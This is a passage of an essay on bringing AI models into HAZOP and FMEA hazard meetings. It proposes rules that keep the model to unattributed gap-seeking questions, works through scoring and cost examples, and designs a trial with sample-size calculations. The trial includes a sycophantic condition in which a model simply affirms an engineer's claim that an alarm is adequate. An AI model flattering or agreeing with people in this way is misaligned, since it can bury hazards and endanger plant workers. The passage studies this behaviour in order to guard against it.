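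Merging failure modes needs as much care as deleting them. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes a multi-institution exercise in which the group cut its list from 46 failure modes to 37 by removing redundant ones, and later had to add others to cover concerns it had missed. Regular testing would deal with "alarm fails" but not with "alarm bypassed", even though the two may look redundant.

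After the model has made its suggestions, five people privately rate the likelihood of an overflow from 1 to 5. Their first ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The facilitator asks for the reasons behind the 2s and the 4 without asking who gave them. In the second round, the ratings are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The worksheet row now looks like this:

| Column | Final entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The tanker holds more than the tank has room for, the driver keeps pumping, and the alarm is off |
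| Consequence | The tank overflows and the vapour may catch fire |
| Safeguard | High-level alarm, which people often bypass during transfers |
| Likelihood | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| Action | Design an automatic shut-off |
| Unresolved objection | One member thinks bypassing is rare because the procedure forbids it. The maintenance lead will log every bypass for a month and report back |

In this version, the remaining objector is probably the engineer, whose view is protected just as the operator's would have been. If the engineer had persuaded the others instead, the worksheet would still include the report of bypassing, and the same month of records could show who was right. The check needs a named person and a date. Otherwise the objection could go unexamined until the next required update, which may be five years away.

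### Rules for the model

The order of the steps prevents the model from agreeing with the first speaker, because it has no output until people have written their own lists. It could still do harm later. A team could limit that risk with five rules:

- The model receives the plant's documents and the list of hazards, but no names, job titles or opinions such as "alarm adequate".
- It suggests only causes, conditions and operating modes that the list may lack, with no more than five suggestions per node.
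- It puts each suggestion as a question for someone with direct knowledge, such as "Does this alarm stay in service during deliveries? Operations to answer."
- It never gives a verdict on a safeguard or declares a question resolved, even if someone asks it to.
- It doesn't rewrite, merge or delete what people have written, and the scribe labels everything that came from it.

Most of these rules follow from the experiments on how models respond to experts, majorities and unattributed text, but the limit of five suggestions is a guess. A team might need more for a complicated node, but a long list would take time from the discussion, and people would be more likely to skim the list.

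The ban on verdicts may keep a correct conclusion from the team. For example, a model with access to maintenance records might correctly conclude that an alarm is unreliable. Under these rules, it could still report that the alarm failed two of its last six tests and leave the team to decide what to do about that. The team can check those test results, unlike a bare opinion that the alarm is "inadequate".

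Under a stricter arrangement, the model would run on the documents before the meeting, and its suggestions would stay sealed until people had finished their own list. Because the model would not have received anyone's views, it could not affirm them. This would also remove what Siddique calls reverse anchoring, in which the AI follows the team's framing. But someone would have to remove the duplicates, and the model could not follow up on anything the operator had written.

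Labelling the model's entries also helps outsiders judge the study. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even if one comes from thorough human reasoning and the other from AI-written failure modes that people accepted without looking for more. Siddique therefore wants safety assessors to ask how the people and the AI worked together and where each safety claim came from.

### Adapting the protocol to FMEA scores

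An FMEA team can follow the same order, with members first listing failure modes privately and later scoring them privately. They could give a range as well as a best estimate for each score, as in IDEA. In the tank example, the operator might score occurrence as 7, with a range of 6 to 8, while an engineer who knows little about deliveries might choose 3, with a range of 2 to 7. The wide range shows the team how unsure the engineer is, which they couldn't tell from the 3 alone.

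The team would then discuss any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, and any on which even one person's score differed widely from the others, for instance by three points or more. Suppose the occurrence scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 7 in the first round and 7, 7, 6, 6 and 3 in the second. With severity at 9 and detection at 4, the second-round median of 6 gives an RPN of 216, and the lowest and highest scores give 108 and 252. The team would record all three RPNs and the reason for the remaining score of 3.

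Experiments support private scoring for numerical estimates in general, and FMEA teams already use it. The three-point trigger is untested. The model should not see the team's scores, because it may anchor on them. If the team wants scores from a model, it should get them separately and look at them only after the second round.

### What the protocol costs

The steps would add about 35 minutes per node, or 23 hours for a plant with forty nodes. Primatech estimates that a study of such a plant takes 80 to 160 hours, so the steps would lengthen it by 15 to 29 per cent. This matters because organisations don't always find time even for ordinary studies, as the hospital trial of FMEA showed.

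To save time, a company could keep the ten minutes of private writing for every node and use the two rounds of rating only for serious scenarios. This would be safer than limiting the full protocol to nodes with severe consequences or a lot of manual work, because someone would have to choose those nodes before the private lists existed and might not realise that deliveries belonged among them.

People working apart can also miss ideas that others would have prompted. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, describes evidence that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones once nobody has to wait for a turn. The operator might not think of the bypass until someone mentions the alarm. A second, shorter period of writing after everyone has read the combined list would help. Western Australia's safety regulator, the Department of Energy,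 Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, also suggests a follow-up session, or time at the start of the next session, for ideas that come to people later.

Writing ideas down may favour engineers, who write more at work. McMillan and colleagues note that organisers can adapt the nominal group technique for people with poor literacy. In a HAZOP, the facilitator could speak to some members privately beforehand and write down the hazards they name. A longer list of hazards is also not always better. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, people working apart produced more good ideas than groups did, but the average quality was about the same, so they also produced more poor ones. A hazard team would have to spend time sorting them.

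### A trial of AI in hazard teams

None of this evidence shows how a sycophantic model affects what a hazard team records. Researchers could test this by having teams analyse an invented plant with built-in hazards that only one member knows about. Siddique has called for controlled studies of safety engineers working with AI in different ways, and this design would be one way to run them.

Each team would have five people, including an engineer, an operator and a facilitator. Everyone would get the same drawings and procedures, plus a private briefing for their role. The operator's briefing would contain five facts about how people really run the plant, for example that they often bypass the alarm during transfers. It would describe these as everyday habits without calling them hazards, because recognising a hazard is part of the task. The engineer's briefing would give honest but incomplete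 reasons to trust the safeguards.

Researchers would randomly assign teams to four conditions. The three that include AI would use the same underlying model, with comments of similar length at the same points in the meeting:

| Condition | Example of the model's output after the engineer calls the alarm adequate |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Neutral | "The drawing shows a high-level alarm on this tank." |
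| Sycophantic | "Agreed. The high-level alarm is an adequate safeguard here." |
| Gap-seeking | "Are there any times when this alarm is out of service?" |

The neutral model is important because any AI might distract people or take up time. If teams recorded 60 per cent of the planted hazards with no AI and 40 per cent with either model, the loss would come from having a model in the meeting rather than from its agreement. If the share fell only with the sycophantic model, agreement would be the likely cause.

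The main outcome would be the share of planted hazards that appear in the final worksheet, judged by people who did not know which condition a team was in. Recordings of the meetings would show whether the operator mentioned each hazard and whether anyone took it up. After the meeting, the researchers could privately ask the operator which hazards they had noticed but not mentioned. The researchers should not ask the operator to list hazards beforehand, since writing them down might make the operator more likely to speak.

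The trial would also need some false concerns, such as a worry about a valve that the documents clearly show has been removed. Without them, a team that wrote down everything anyone said would get a perfect score. Researchers should assign conditions only after all five people have arrived. When too few students came to a group session in one of their experiments, Diehl and Stroebe tested them individually, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

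### How many teams it would take

Suppose the trial has to detect a fall from 60 to 40 per cent between two conditions. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. With one planted hazard per team, the number of teams in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)²

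n = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 94

The term 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 reflects how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the trial has to detect.

Planting five hazards per team gives more information, but not five times as much. A team with a talkative operator will tend to record several of them, and a team with a quiet one may record none. If the correlation between results from the same team is 0.2, the number of hazards needed rises by a factor of

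1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Each condition then needs 94 × 1.8 = 169 planted hazards. At five per team, that is about 34 teams. Other assumptions give quite different numbers:

| Fall in the share recorded | Hazards per team | Correlation within a team | Teams per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 1 | Not applicable | 94 |
| 60% to 40% | 5 | 0.2 | 34 |
| 60% to 40% | 5 | 0.5 | 56 |
| 60% to 40% | 10 | 0.2 | 26 |
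| 60% to 50% | 5 | 0.2 | 138 |
| 28% to 19% | 5 | 0.2 | 124 |

The last row shows why the researchers would need a pilot. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, unassisted groups mentioned only 28 per cent of the private facts about the best candidate. If hazard teams without AI recorded that few of the planted hazards, even a one-third drop would be hard to detect. In the pilot, the researchers could make the hazards easier to recognise until these teams recorded about 60 per cent of them.

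With 34 teams in each of four conditions, the trial would need 136 teams, or 680 people. That is several times as many as took part in the HAZOP voting study, and the researchers would also want some spare teams. This sample size is for one main comparison, between the sycophantic and neutral models. If the researchers gave equal weight to three comparisons and corrected for the added risk of a false positive, they would need about 45 teams per condition.

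Students would be much easier to recruit, and a trial with them could show whether the effect exists. But they would not have to work with the engineer the following week. Researchers might sensibly start with students and then repeat the most informative comparison with people from operating plants, still using the invented plant so that nobody's safety depended on the result.

This trial would test the models, not the node protocol, because all the teams would run their meetings the same way. A second trial could give every team the sycophantic model and compare an ordinary meeting, in which the model comments as people talk, with the full protocol, in which it comments last and follows the five rules. If sycophancy had reduced the share of recorded hazards to 40 per cent and the protocol restored it to 60 per cent, the same calculation would apply, and 68 teams would be enough to detect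 the difference.
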